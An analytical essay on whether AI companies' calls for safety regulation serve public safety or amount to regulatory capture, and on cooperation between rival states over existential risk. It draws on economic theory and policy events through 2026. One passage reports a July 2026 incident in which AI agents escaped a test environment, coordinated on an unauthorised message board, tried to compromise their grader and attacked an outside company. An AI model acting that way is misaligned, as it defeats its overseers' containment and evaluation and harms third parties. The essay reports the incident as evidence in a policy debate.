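# Industry influence on AI safety regulation and great-power cooperation on existential risk

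## The two disputes and the terms they use

Since 2023 the heads of several large artificial intelligence companies have publicly warned that their own technology could cause a catastrophe, and some have asked governments to regulate it. Over the same period, researchers, companies and officials have argued that rival powers, above all the United States and China, share an interest in preventing such a catastrophe. Some critics suspect the companies of seeking rules that would hurt smaller competitors, while others think the companies ask for rules in public and work to weaken them in private. Appeals to a shared interest between rivals are also met with suspicion, since a state that persuades its rival to slow down may only want to get ahead. In both disputes, outsiders cannot see what the speaker believes, and the speaker often has something to gain from being believed.

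### Frontier developers, existential risk and regulatory capture

A frontier developer is a company, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. Which models are most capable changes from month to month, so legislators have looked for a measurable threshold. California's Senate Bill 53, which became law on 29 September 2025, sets the threshold at models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, including later fine-tuning, according to the text in AGORA, an online archive of AI laws (*California SB 53*, 2025). The heavier duties, such as publishing a plan for managing catastrophic risk, apply only to developers with revenue above $500 million in the previous year. The legislators wrote that they wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier, but that those companies' models might eventually need a separate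 law.

Existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (Bostrom, 2013) distinguishes four classes of it: extinction, permanent stagnation, technological maturity reached in an irreparably flawed form, and technological maturity reached in good order but later ruined. California's SB 53 uses the term "catastrophic risk", which covers much smaller harms. It means a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model helping with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without human oversight, or escaping control. Because the law's threshold is so far below extinction, a company can support it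 without believing that AI poses an existential risk.

The breadth of Bostrom's definition matters for the dispute about states. Every government has a reason to avoid extinction, which would spare nobody, but permanent rule by one power would be a victory for its rulers, even if its subjects might well consider it a future flawed beyond repair. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) sorts expert opinion into three groups. Those who hold the "dominance" doctrine expect the first builder of sufficiently advanced AI to gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead large enough to dominate all rivals. Those who hold the "extinction" doctrine expect humans to lose control of such a system whoever builds it. Those who hold the "replacement" doctrine expect AI to take over much human work without either result. If the extinction doctrine is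 right, rival states plainly share an interest in avoiding that outcome. If the dominance doctrine is right, each also has a reason to try to build the system first. Many experts hedge between these two doctrines.

Regulatory capture occurs when regulation is steered towards the interests of the regulated industry and away from those of the public. The New Rambler's *What Is Regulatory Capture?* quotes a stricter definition from the Harvard professors Daniel Carpenter and David Moss, who add that the steering must be consistent or repeated and must happen "by the intent and action of the industry itself". Under their definition, a clumsy rule that happens to benefit an industry is not capture. According to *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), a legal article, the economist Ernesto Dal Bó uses a looser definition that covers any process by which special interests affect state intervention. By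 his standard, almost all successful lobbying is capture, including lobbying that improves a law. *How Do AI Companies Fine-Tune Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) stays closer to Carpenter and Moss. It treats industry participation as an important part of policymaking, and uses "capture" for cases where companies co-opt the rules to put private welfare above public welfare. Companies can do this by obtaining extra rules that keep competitors out, or by getting rules weakened or blocked, which is known as corrosive capture.

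The weak point in all the stricter definitions is the term "the public interest". In ProMarket, Carpenter suggests inferring it from the statutes Congress has passed and treating capture as a matter of degree. This approach works reasonably well for an agency carrying out a law, but it helps less with AI, where much of the fight is over which laws to pass and there is often no statute to measure against.

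The other difficulty is evidence. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, complain that observers allege capture far more often than they show it. Their favourite cautionary case is an 1892 letter in which Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer, advised a railroad president not to seek repeal of the Interstate Commerce Act. Olney wrote that the commission satisfied the public's demand for supervision of the railroads, though that supervision was "almost entirely nominal", and that it would come round to the railroads' view as it aged. Scholars have cited the letter ever since as proof of capture, but Carpenter and Moss observe that it proves only what a man with a stake in the outcome predicted. Showing how the commission behaved requires separate evidence. A candid email from an AI executive would also need to be checked against evidence of what happened, whether it made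 the company look cynical or noble.

### Belief, gain and merit

The *Statement on AI Risk*, a single sentence published by the American non-profit Center for AI Safety on 30 May 2023, is a reference point in both disputes. It declares that "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", and ranks that risk with pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories include Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, and Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited computer scientists in the world. Several professors in China also signed, among them Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua University, but they did so as individuals and did not commit their government to anything. The centre's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) notes that no leader from Meta had signed. In it, the centre's director, Dan Hendrycks, argues that the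 world has cooperated to reduce the risk of nuclear war and should put the same effort into AI.

Some people were suspicious of the campaign within hours. The Los Angeles Times' *Prominent AI leaders warn of 'risk of extinction' from new technology* (2023) reported speculation by the technology writer Alex Kantrowitz that the campaign might be linked to AI executives' calls for regulation. It also noted that companies such as Facebook had asked for regulation before and then taken part when legislators wrote the laws. The newspaper's columnist Brian Merchant had already written that for a man in Altman's position, apocalyptic talk "serves your marketing strategy".

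Merchant's point is about who gains from the warning. It leaves open whether Altman believes the warning and whether the policies he asks for are good. People on all sides confuse these questions. They treat a company's profit from a warning as proof that the warning is insincere, or treat sincerity as proof that the company's proposal is wise. But a company can profit from a warning it believes, and the merit of its proposal depends on what the rule would do once in force.

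Suppose the head of a large AI company sincerely fears that AI models will help terrorists make a virus. She proposes that every developer employ two hundred security staff, because her own company does. Her rule would shut down a ten-person start-up whose models could not help anyone make a virus. A competitor does not believe AI models pose this danger. He already pays outsiders to test his models because his business customers insist on it, and he asks legislators to make testing compulsory so that cheaper rivals have to pay for it too. If the tests catch dangerous models, his request benefits the public even though his motive is selfish.

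Both halves of the example are plausible. Legislators who know they don't understand a technology well ask people who do, and *Law Proofing the Future* points out that in AI those people mostly work for the dominant companies, which have a stake in the answer. An honest expert there may recommend what her employer already does simply because she knows it best. As for the competitor, California legislators recorded in SB 53 that the major developers already published safety frameworks voluntarily, and that not all developers reported enough. A law that makes such reporting compulsory requires little extra work from companies that already do it and more from rivals that don't. This gives the first group an advantage, but it doesn't affect whether the reports will reveal a danger in time.

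### Cheap talk and costly signals

Economists call a statement cheap talk when making it does not directly affect anyone's payoff. Such talk can still convey information. Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, imagine a company, Rayco, that has a demanding job and an undemanding one to fill and does not know whether an applicant, Sally, has high or low ability. If her ability is high, she gets a payoff of 2 from the demanding job and 0 from the other. If it is low, she gets 0 from the demanding job, which would only wear her out, and 1 from the undemanding one. In both cases she wants Rayco to know the truth, so Rayco can believe her. But if the low-ability payoff from the demanding job were 2, perhaps because it pays better and nobody can check her work, Sally would claim high ability whether or not she had it. Rayco would know this, so her claim would carry no information.

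Most real cases lie between these two extremes. Sobel and Crawford (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, analyzed the case where the speaker wants to exaggerate by a limited amount. In Farrell and Rabin's retelling, Sally's true ability is *t* and she would like Rayco to believe it is *t* + *b*. Rayco can't trust a precise claim, because it would discount any number she gave and she would inflate the number further to compensate. Vague claims can still be credible if Rayco distinguishes only a few broad grades of ability, since the next grade up may be a bigger lie than Sally wants to tell. As *b* grows and interests diverge, the grades that Rayco can trust become fewer and broader.

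Whether AI company heads' warnings are evidence of belief depends largely on whether they would want the public to believe in the danger even if there were none. Merchant's argument implies that they would, because a product that sounds terrifyingly powerful sells. If so, executives who didn't believe in the danger would have signed the 2023 statement as readily as those who did, and their signatures are no evidence of belief. The reply is that fear also makes regulation more likely and puts off cautious customers, which executives who didn't believe in the danger would rather avoid. Both effects are plausible, and the executives' words alone cannot show which is larger. The signatures of academics with no company to promote are better evidence that the worry is genuine, at least among them.

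In March 2023 Elon Musk and many others signed a letter calling for a six-month pause in AI development. According to the Los Angeles Times, no executives of the major AI companies supported it. Two months later several of them signed a one-sentence statement that committed them to no specific action. This counts somewhat against them, though less than it seems to. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) describes worried developers as stuck in a collective action problem, in which each may fear the outcome and still see no use in stopping alone. Musk's signature on the pause letter is also ambiguous evidence of his motives, because he was soon reported to be backing a competitor to ChatGPT, and a company that starts late gains when the leaders stop.

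Actions that cost the speaker something are better evidence. A costly signal is an action that would be too expensive for someone who did not mean what they say. Researchers at CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, use a slightly wider definition, which includes promises that the speaker would pay a price for breaking, and they distinguish four kinds:

- **Tying hands:** a public commitment, for instance to test models, that would be embarrassing to abandon.
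- **Sunk costs:** money spent at the outset, as on large testing facilities.
- **Installment costs:** a price that the speaker goes on paying later, such as continuing checks on how data centres use their AI chips.
- **Reducible costs:** spending up front that the speaker may partly recover, such as research into models whose workings people can interpret.

A public commitment is the weakest of these where nobody is likely to punish a breach.

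Two releases from 2026 show how to apply the test evenly. The University of Maryland's *The Deferral Trap* recounts that on 7 April Anthropic published a 244-page safety report on Claude Mythos Preview, a model it had decided not to release to the public because of its hacking abilities. It gave selected technology partners access so that they could strengthen their defences first. Anthropic gave up general sales of its most capable model, which a company indifferent to the danger would have had less reason to do. The sacrifice was limited, though, because the partners still used the model and the announcement advertised its power. The decision is also evidence about Anthropic's fear of cyberattacks, and only indirectly about its fear of extinction. That summer, OpenAI restricted the release of its GPT-5.6 models, reportedly at the US government's request (Chatham House, *The US government's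 latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals*, 2026). If so, the restriction is weaker evidence of OpenAI's own beliefs, because a company that saw no danger might have complied too.

Governments face the harder version of the problem. *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, a study in international relations, explains that a speaker cannot credibly reveal private information when others know she has a reason to misrepresent it, and that among states this failure can end in war. A government that promises to hold back on AI if its rival does has a reason to make that promise whether or not it means it. Costly signals help, but CSET's *Summary of Decoding Intentions* cautions that companies may count costs differently from governments, and from companies in other countries, so a sacrifice that impresses people in Washington may be seen as a publicity exercise in Beijing.

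### From the 2023 statement to late 2026

Binding rules came more slowly than warnings. In November 2023, at a summit at Bletchley Park in England, the British government released a policy paper, signed by 28 countries, calling for closer scrutiny of the next generation of models. Most of the major American AI companies signed a non-binding agreement to let governments test models before release. Platformer's *The case for a little AI regulation* defended such steps against the charge that every safety rule is regulatory capture, but also reported the objection that they would benefit only the biggest companies.

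California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a more demanding bill than its successor, SB 53, after the 2024 legislative session. An analysis for the California State Assembly describes SB 53 as "much narrower" and "very light-touch". Scher and colleagues report that in late 2025 tens of thousands of people signed a call to prohibit superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, until scientists broadly agree that developers can build it safely and the public strongly supports it.

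On 2 June 2026 a US executive order asked companies to voluntarily submit models for 30 days of safety testing before general release. According to Chatham House, lobbying had reportedly cut the period from 90 days. *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026), a GitHub copy of the list of signatories to a public statement of that name by employees of frontier AI companies, had 1,134 entries as of 28 July, including 533 from Anthropic and 330 from OpenAI. On that list, 267 signatories withheld their names, perhaps because they thought signing openly would harm them. In September Amodei published an essay in favour of pacing, which means deliberately slowing gains in capability so that safety work can keep up. That month the American and Chinese governments also agreed to hold a dialogue on AI.

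By then the two disputes had become hard to separate. Companies and officials bring foreign rivals into arguments about domestic rules. Amadori and colleagues quote Amodei's view that democracies can prevail only if their companies have better models than companies in China, and Chatham House lists the fear of losing America's edge over China among Washington's worries about regulation.

International cooperation also depends on domestic regulation. Private companies train most of the leading models, so two governments that agreed to hold back would have to bind companies at home. The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues, who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit, would prohibit training runs above 10^24 operations, a hundredth of the California threshold, and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and that limit. It would also forbid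 anyone to keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside monitored facilities. Each rule would need a domestic law or regulator to enforce it, as well as verification, the means by which each party checks that the others comply. Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for the agreement does not exist. They also estimate that a pause by the United States alone might last only about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up, which gives American companies an argument against strict rules at home. Companies influential enough to block those rules could also block the agreement, and a government that cannot bind its own companies has little to offer a rival in return for restraint.

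## The argument that calls for regulation protect large AI companies

A large company that asks the government to regulate it invites the suspicion that it can comply with rules its competitors can't. Economists have developed this suspicion into a theory, with examples from oil, airlines, banking and liquor. Since 2023, critics have applied the theory to AI companies that warn of catastrophe.

### Altman's licensing proposal

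On 16 May 2023 Sam Altman testified before a subcommittee of the US Senate Judiciary Committee. He told Senator John Kennedy that he would create an agency that "licenses any effort above a certain scale of capabilities", according to Fox News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman invites federal regulation on artificial intelligence*. The agency could withdraw licences and would enforce safety standards. Altman also wanted tests before release, according to DW's *ChatGPT chief urges AI regulation in US Senate testimony*. PBS's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman testifies before Senate Judiciary Committee* (2023) noted that the agency might be American or global.

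In Tech Policy Press' *Transcript* of the hearing, Senator Dick Durbin says he can't recall large corporations coming to "plead with us to regulate them". Altman presented oversight as a burden on his own company. GeekWire's *OpenAI's Sam Altman calls for incredible scrutiny of major AI tech companies* reports that he told Senator Cory Booker few companies would have the resources to train frontier models, so there should be "incredible scrutiny on us and our competitors". A suspicious listener could take the same remark to describe a market limited to a few companies, which any newcomer would need a licence to enter.

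The most hostile replies came from inside the industry. In June 2023 the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen argued that AI executives stood to make more money if regulation created a cartel of government-approved suppliers, protected from competition by start-ups and open-source software. That autumn Andrew Ng, a co-founder of the research team Google Brain, argued that some large technology companies were spreading fear of human extinction to avoid competing with open source. Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, accused Altman, Hassabis and Amodei by name of attempting regulatory capture.

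### Why an industry would want regulation

Stigler made the classic economic argument half a century earlier in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), writing that an industry usually acquires its regulation, which is "designed and operated primarily for its benefit". Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"* that the article never uses the phrase "regulatory capture", though readers have identified it with the idea ever since.

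Stigler proposed that any industry with enough political power will try to control who may enter it. The United States limited oil imports, and by his figures the quotas cost American consumers $5 billion or more a year, although the industry would have found $2.5 billion in cash equally attractive. He argued that the industry did not ask for cash because a subsidy would draw in new refineries and leave less for existing ones, whereas import quotas let existing refineries keep the gain. The Civil Aeronautics Board, which licensed American airlines, had not let any new trunk carrier start since its creation in 1938. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation had used its power over deposit insurance to cut the rate of new bank openings by 60%.

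Consumers outnumber refiners, and Stigler thought a direct and informed vote would have rejected such schemes. But $5 billion spread over some 200 million Americans comes to about $25 each, which is hardly worth a campaign, while the quotas were worth enough to refiners to justify a permanent lobbyist. According to ProMarket (2021), Stigler took from the economist Mancur Olson the point that a compact group organises more easily than a scattered one. Capture does not require bribery. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026) observes that it often works through gaps in expertise, staff who move between regulators and companies, and power over the agenda.

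Stigler wrote mostly about conflicts between an industry and its customers or other industries. The complaint about AI concerns large companies against small ones in the same industry, so Salop and Scheffman (1983) is more relevant. *Raising Rivals' Costs* compares two ways to hurt a competitor. A company that sells below cost to ruin a smaller rival loses money first, and loses it faster than the rival does, in the hope of earning it back later. A company that raises its rival's costs can gain at once, even if the rival stays in business, because a rival with higher costs produces less, which allows a higher price. One of the paper's examples is a mandatory product standard, which may exclude rivals while costing the dominant company almost nothing.

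They also work out when this is profitable. Their model has one dominant company and a fringe of small ones that each accept the market price. When the small companies' costs go up, they supply less and the price rises. The dominant company gains if the price it can get for its existing output rises by more than its average cost does. Suppose a rule adds $10 to the cost of each unit the small companies sell and $1 to the dominant company's, and the price rises by $6. The dominant company then makes $5 more on every unit. But if customers would stop buying rather than pay more, the price doesn't rise and the company loses $1 on every unit. A large AI company would be in a similar position if its customers could easily switch to foreign or free models that the rule didn't cover.

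An industry that wants protection must still give legislators a reason they can repeat in public. The economist Bruce Yandle began to see how this works in 1976, when he joined the Council on Wage and Price Stability, a US government body, to review proposed regulations. He met industry representatives who did not always mind costly rules and sometimes feared he would get rid of them. *Bootleggers and Baptists* (Yandle, 1983) explains their attitude using the example of laws that close bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists campaign for these laws because they disapprove of alcohol. Bootleggers, who sell it illegally, support them because their legal competitors close for the day.

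Yandle (1999), in *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect*, adds that moral appeals and campaign money each fail alone, and that bootleggers care about the details of a law. They would never back a ban on drinking on Sundays, because it would lose them customers. His main example from the 1970s is the 1977 Clean Air Act, which made every new coal-fired power station install expensive scrubbers whether or not it burned dirty coal. Groups with a stake in high-sulphur eastern coal welcomed the law, as did most environmental groups, but miners of cleaner western coal had no reason to welcome it. Yandle lists signs that suggest such a coalition, including stricter limits for new plants than for old ones and rules that prescribe a technology rather than a result.

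The 2023 hearing looks much like Yandle's pattern. Another witness, the scientist Gary Marcus, told the senators that the big companies' preferred plan "boils down to trust us" and that OpenAI had become largely beholden to Microsoft. He had no frontier model to protect, yet he too asked for a new agency, at cabinet level. The R Street Institute, an American think tank, casts AI safety advocates as the Baptists. Altman is harder to place because he made the moral case himself while running a company that might profit. Yandle had seen a similar overlap in climate politics, where he wrote that the bootleggers had started to appear in Baptist costume.

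### Who pays for a $10 million audit

Suppose a law requires every developer of advanced models to buy a yearly outside audit for $10 million. The audit would cost 0.02% of revenue for a company with revenue of $50 billion, 2% for one with $500 million, and 100% for a start-up with $10 million. If the two larger companies keep a tenth of their revenue as profit before paying for the audit, it would take 0.2% of profit from the first and 20% from the second.

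An audit costs the same whether a company serves one customer or a million, unlike the costs in Salop and Scheffman's main model. Hviid and Olczak note in *Raising rivals' fixed costs* that the traditional literature concentrates on costs that vary with output. A fixed fee gives the smaller company no reason to produce less or charge more while it stays in business. The large company therefore gains only if the fee closes a rival or stops one from starting, and Salop and Scheffman allow for both. If the $500 million company shut down and a fifth of its customers moved to the large one, the extra $100 million of revenue would bring in $10 million of profit, enough to pay for the large company's own audit.

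If the law exempts every company with revenue of $500 million or less, roughly as California's SB 53 does for its heavier duties, the smaller company pays nothing and the larger one still pays $10 million, which slightly favours the newcomer. The barrier moves to the threshold, because a company that grows past it owes the whole fee at once. At the same profit margin, that company must reach $600 million in revenue before it earns as much as it did at $500 million. Some owners might prefer to stay below the threshold or sell to a larger company. Still, delaying the growth of a company that already has $500 million in revenue probably harms competition less than a fee that drives start-ups out of business.

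However, a well-funded laboratory with no revenue would be exempt from audits even if it trained a dangerous model. Legislators could close this safety gap by also counting computing power or research spending, but the audits would then apply to some of the newcomers they meant to spare.

Stigler argued that controls on an industry with many companies tend to favour the small ones, because a small company has more political influence than its market share would give it. Under the original oil quotas, for example, the smallest refineries could import 11.4% of their daily needs and the largest only 3.8%. A revenue exemption for AI start-ups would fit that pattern.

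### Metcalf on capture in AI safety

Thomas Metcalf, a philosopher at the University of Bonn, applies the idea of regulatory capture to AI safety at length in *AI safety and regulatory capture* (2025), published in *AI & Society*. Regulatory capture, as he defines it, happens when organisations with economic or political power use regulations "to unjustly enrich themselves". A company that profits from a fair and necessary rule does not meet this definition, so anyone who calls a rule captured must first judge whether the rule itself is justified.

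Metcalf finds AI safety prone to capture because the subject is technically complex, the stakes are high, and a few large companies hold most of the power. Each condition fits part of the older theory. Complexity makes officials depend on experts whom the companies employ. High stakes make a costly rule awkward to vote against, and because the worst harms have not happened, it is hard to show that a rule fails to prevent them. A few companies can coordinate their lobbying in the way Olson described. Metcalf also notes that between 62% and 79% of people in surveys support regulating AI, which suggests that many people could fill the role of Yandle's Baptists.

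He expects harms familiar from other industries. Captured rules would entrench the leading companies, weaken competition, and create unjust barriers that hurt smaller developers and the public. He presents this as a reason for caution, and says that how a government designs its rules matters as much as what it wants them to achieve.

Metcalf finds the existing remedies insufficient or poorly worked out. *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020) proposes one of them, in which governments set the goals and private regulators compete to supervise companies. The proposal responds to real weaknesses of public agencies, which work far more slowly than AI advances, have little money for new methods and have no authority beyond national borders. *Both eyes open* (2023) argues that such a market would be harder to capture because it would contain many private regulators with overlapping duties, but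 the paper does not model this. It also warns that companies could reward regulators for approving their AI systems, and that the prize for being first to market might outweigh any incentive a government could offer. Regulation could then be worse than none, since it would reassure decision-makers just when they ought to act. A company that chooses and pays its own regulator can also switch to a more lenient one, so the government would have to watch the regulators closely, with the same shortage of money and expertise.

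### How far the premises hold

The argument holds only if small companies bear the cost of regulation, and several proposals exempt them. Altman's proposed licence would apply only above a certain scale of capability. A proposal from the Carnegie Endowment (2025) would regulate large AI developers as companies, rather than particular models or uses. A ten-person start-up that builds an app on another company's model would have no obligations under either plan. The expense of training is also already a barrier to entry. If a competitive model costs $1 billion to train, a $10 million audit adds 1%, and a newcomer that can raise $1 billion can also raise the extra $10 million.

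That answers the complaint about fees better than the complaint about licences. A licence depends on an official's decision, and the Civil Aeronautics Board would not have certified a new trunk airline however much it offered to pay. The companies most at risk are those just behind the leaders, which would need the agency's permission just as they became serious competitors. Safety rules also have real costs. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) reports two examples from the economist Sam Peltzman: proving a new drug safe and effective is far easier for an established company than for a small innovator, and the Dodd-Frank financial reforms of 2010 led many smaller banks to leave the market. Peltzman accepts that such rules may still do more good than harm.

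The critics' argument is strongest for open-weight models. Their developers publish the weights, the numbers a model learns in training, so anyone can download, run and change the model. Whether a safety rule burdens these developers depends on what it requires. They can test a model and publish the results before releasing the weights, just as OpenAI can before offering a model to customers. But they can't recall a model once thousands of people have copies, or stop those people from removing the safeguards. A law that required such control would burden OpenAI very little, because OpenAI runs its leading models on its own servers, but it would in effect ban open weights. Such a law closely resembles Salop and Scheffman's mandatory standard. Legislators might still have good reason to pass it, because if a model could help someone build a weapon, the loss of control is the hazard they are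 trying to prevent. The burden would also not fall only on weaker companies, since Meta, one of the largest companies in the world, has published the weights of many of its models.

Standing to gain from a rule does not prove that someone supports it for that reason. At the hearing, Senator Richard Blumenthal quoted Altman's statement that superhuman machine intelligence is "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". Altman wrote it early in 2015, months before he co-founded OpenAI, when he had no model to protect from competitors. This is some evidence that he was sincere, though it leaves open whether he would have asked for a licensing agency without a company to protect. Nor does profiting from a rule show that the rule is unnecessary, as one of Yandle's own cases illustrates. When rules to protect the northern spotted owl closed more than five million acres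 of federal forest to loggers, lumber prices rose sharply and the timber company Weyerhaeuser's quarterly profit rose 81% on the year before, to $86.6 million, but this was not evidence that the owl was safe. The critics of 2023 had interests too. Andreessen's firm invests in start-ups, Ng helps to found them, and LeCun's employer was giving its models away, so if profit discredits Altman's case for licensing, it also discredits the critics' case against it.

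There is also reason to doubt that capture is the rule. A fifty-year retrospective in ProMarket lists overclaiming as the first weakness of Stigler's article and gives his most famous line as the main example. Stigler's own data are more mixed than that line suggests. He studied the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the early 1930s and found that states allowed heavier four-wheel trucks where railways had less to fear from them, where farmers owned many trucks, and where the roads were good. The limits therefore reflected the interests of farmers, and of a public that didn't want heavy trucks to wreck its roads, as well as those of the railways. Together the three factors explained about half of the variation between states. As Yandle recounts, Peltzman later built this into the theory by arguing that regulators must balance the demands on them, so no single group gets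 everything it wants and the public gets something.

### What companies would support and oppose

If the argument is right, a large AI company can be expected to support requirements that cost the same whatever a company's size, such as audits and licences, especially those it already meets. It would prefer rules that prescribe detailed procedures like its own to rules that set a required result, which a newcomer might achieve at lower cost. It would also want strict rules for new models and lenient ones for models already on sale. A company that sells access to its models would also favour limits on publishing model weights.

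If the argument is right, the same company should oppose exemptions for smaller rivals. It should also oppose a tax on revenue or computing power, because the largest companies would pay the most. Yandle asks whether anyone can think of a firm that has lobbied for more taxes. The industry should also divide, with start-ups and open-weight developers opposing the rules that the leaders want. The large companies already disagreed about what law they wanted in May 2023, when Christina Montgomery of IBM testified that Congress should regulate particular uses of AI rather than the technology itself.

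It would count against the argument if a large company supported a law that binds it but exempts its smaller rivals, unless the company was accepting a mild law to head off a harsher one. It would also count against the argument if a large company campaigned against an audit it could easily afford. AI Accountability Lab's *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, a 2026 study of 100 articles about AI policy, found that the industry's most common message was that regulation stifles innovation. A company that wanted regulation to hold back its competitors would have little reason to spread that message.

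## The argument that AI companies need common rules to slow down

A company that thinks its next model is too dangerous is free to delay it. Executives who ask for regulation instead usually explain that if their company slowed down alone, a less careful competitor would take the lead and the public would be no safer. If they are right, a company can sincerely want a law that restrains it, as long as the law also restrains its competitors. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* argues that shared safety standards would let developers act cautiously without falling behind. OpenAI also complains that it increasingly has to make serious safety decisions without knowing whether other companies follow comparable standards.

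### Why a company might want to be bound

Suppose two companies can each race or slow down. If both slow down, each gets a payoff of 3. If both race, the danger cuts that to 1. A company that slows down while the other races gets 0. The remedy they need depends on what a company gets for racing alone. If it gets 4, racing gives the higher payoff whatever the other company does, so a promise to slow down is worthless unless someone can punish a breach. A fine of 2 would be enough, because slowing down would then bring 3 rather than 2 if the other company slowed down, and 0 rather than -1 if it raced.

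But if the lone racer gets only 2, because the lead isn't worth the extra danger, neither company wants to race if the other has slowed down, though each would still race if it expected the other to. The companies then need only a reliable way to check on each other, not a fine. OpenAI's complaint about not knowing what others do fits this case. Dario Amodei of Anthropic wants compliance to be compulsory, because a single company that refused could endanger the public.

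*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) shows mathematically how a rule can benefit the companies it binds. It models two companies, one that makes a general-purpose AI model and a specialist that adapts it for a particular use, such as medical screening. A regulator first announces a minimum level of safety for one or both of them. The companies then agree how to divide the revenue, the model maker invests in safety, and the specialist adds more. In the simplest version, revenue rises in proportion to the safety of the finished product, and each company's cost rises with the square of the safety it adds.

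Suppose, for example, that each unit of safety brings in $4 million, which the two companies split equally, and that adding *x* units costs a company *x*² million dollars. Without regulation, each company adds one unit, because beyond that point more safety would cost it more than its half of the extra revenue. The product has two units of safety, and each company makes $3 million.

If the regulator requires the specialist alone to deliver 1.8 units, the model maker invests nothing, because it knows the specialist must reach 1.8 from any starting point. The model maker makes $3.6 million, while the specialist does all the work and is left with $0.36 million. The product is less safe than it was without the rule, which is what Laufer and his co-authors mean by backfiring.

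If the regulator instead requires two units from the model maker and four in the finished product, each company makes $4 million and the product is twice as safe as it was without regulation. The companies could not easily reach this outcome through an informal agreement, because once the model maker had delivered its two units, the specialist could make $5 million by adding only one. The rule is a commitment device that holds each company to an effort that is worthwhile only if the other makes it too.

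In a more complex example with three specialists, Laufer and colleagues found that a weak standard for the specialists alone lowered safety in two of the three fields, while standards for both sides improved safety without reducing performance. This is a reason to doubt IBM's 2023 advice to Congress to regulate uses of AI rather than the technology. It supports Anthropic or OpenAI less strongly, because the companies in the model are partners who share revenue. Frontier developers compete for customers, so a rule that helped one could easily hurt another.

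### Amodei's plan of September 2026

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, Amodei (2026) gives two reasons for slowing down that he did not have in 2023. The first is that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because companies were using AI to build the next generation of AI, which is called recursive self-improvement. The second is an incident at OpenAI in July. *AI Pacing Agreements*, a guide for companies by the law firm Holland & Knight, reports that about 1,200 AI agents escaped from OpenAI's closed test environment. About 95% of them ran an internal research model. The agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unauthorised message board and tried to compromise the system that was grading them. Hundreds attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

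Nobody was hurt and the damage was small. But Amodei worries that within six to twelve months, a more capable swarm with the same faults could take over the entire internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He thinks earlier calls for a pause made little sense because the models of 2023 were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling dangerous ones. He compares slowing down then to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models do show how training goes wrong, so he believes an extra year or two of research could greatly reduce the risk.

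Amodei's plan has three steps. In the first, each frontier developer gives embedded evaluators lasting, employee-like access so they can check its safety practices, report incidents and examine how it trains its models. He takes the idea from banking, where supervisors sometimes work inside the banks. Anthropic committed to this step immediately and asked governments to require it of other developers.

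In the second, developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress. Miller (2026) reports in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that Amodei asked for a waiver to let developers discuss joint limits, because antitrust law restricts what competitors may agree to. Amodei would prefer regulation that covers every American frontier developer, since it would also bind those unwilling to cooperate.

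The third step is to coordinate with authoritarian governments, as far as the parties can verify compliance. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* describes four possible levels of agreement with China, from a ban on AI-assisted bioweapons to a full pause. Meanwhile, Amodei would keep export controls in place.

Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis endorsed versions of the plan within hours. Altman promised evaluators the same access at OpenAI, which would be a concession by his company, while Musk made no commitment when he wrote "Dario is right".

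Il Foglio's *The vices and virtues of the AI giants* (2026) draws the same distinction within Amodei's plan. Anthropic has to spend money on evaluators and give up some confidentiality and freedom to manage, so the Italian newspaper considers that commitment credible. The other two steps are demands that would also bind competitors. The newspaper also asks whether a global agreement on speed is needed to stop an agent escaping from a badly configured test environment, and suggests certified containment, rapid incident reports and full civil liability for negligent releases.

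This is a good objection to citing the July incident as an argument for pacing, because better containment might have prevented it at any speed. Amodei also has to show that safety work can't keep up at the current speed, and the recent acceleration in AI progress is better evidence for that. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a Californian non-profit, estimated in November that the ability of Anthropic's models to do well-specified tasks was improving about twice as fast as a year earlier. Faster progress gives safety researchers less time between models, though the estimate doesn't show how much time they need.

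### The five principles of November

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, outlines a law for the United States. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, it would apply only to frontier developers and exempt smaller companies. It has five principles:

1. Developers would assess the risks whenever they begin to train a new frontier model or to use it internally, as well as when they release it. They would also report serious incidents.
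2. Government agencies, or outside organisations they license, would test models for dangers in biology, cybersecurity, loss of control and national security. Regulators could block a release, a training run or internal use that posed an unacceptable risk.
3. Every frontier developer would have to accept embedded evaluators.
4. A developer that had trained a much more capable model would wait 60 to 90 days before using it to improve the next frontier models, except for safety work. An agency could extend the wait.
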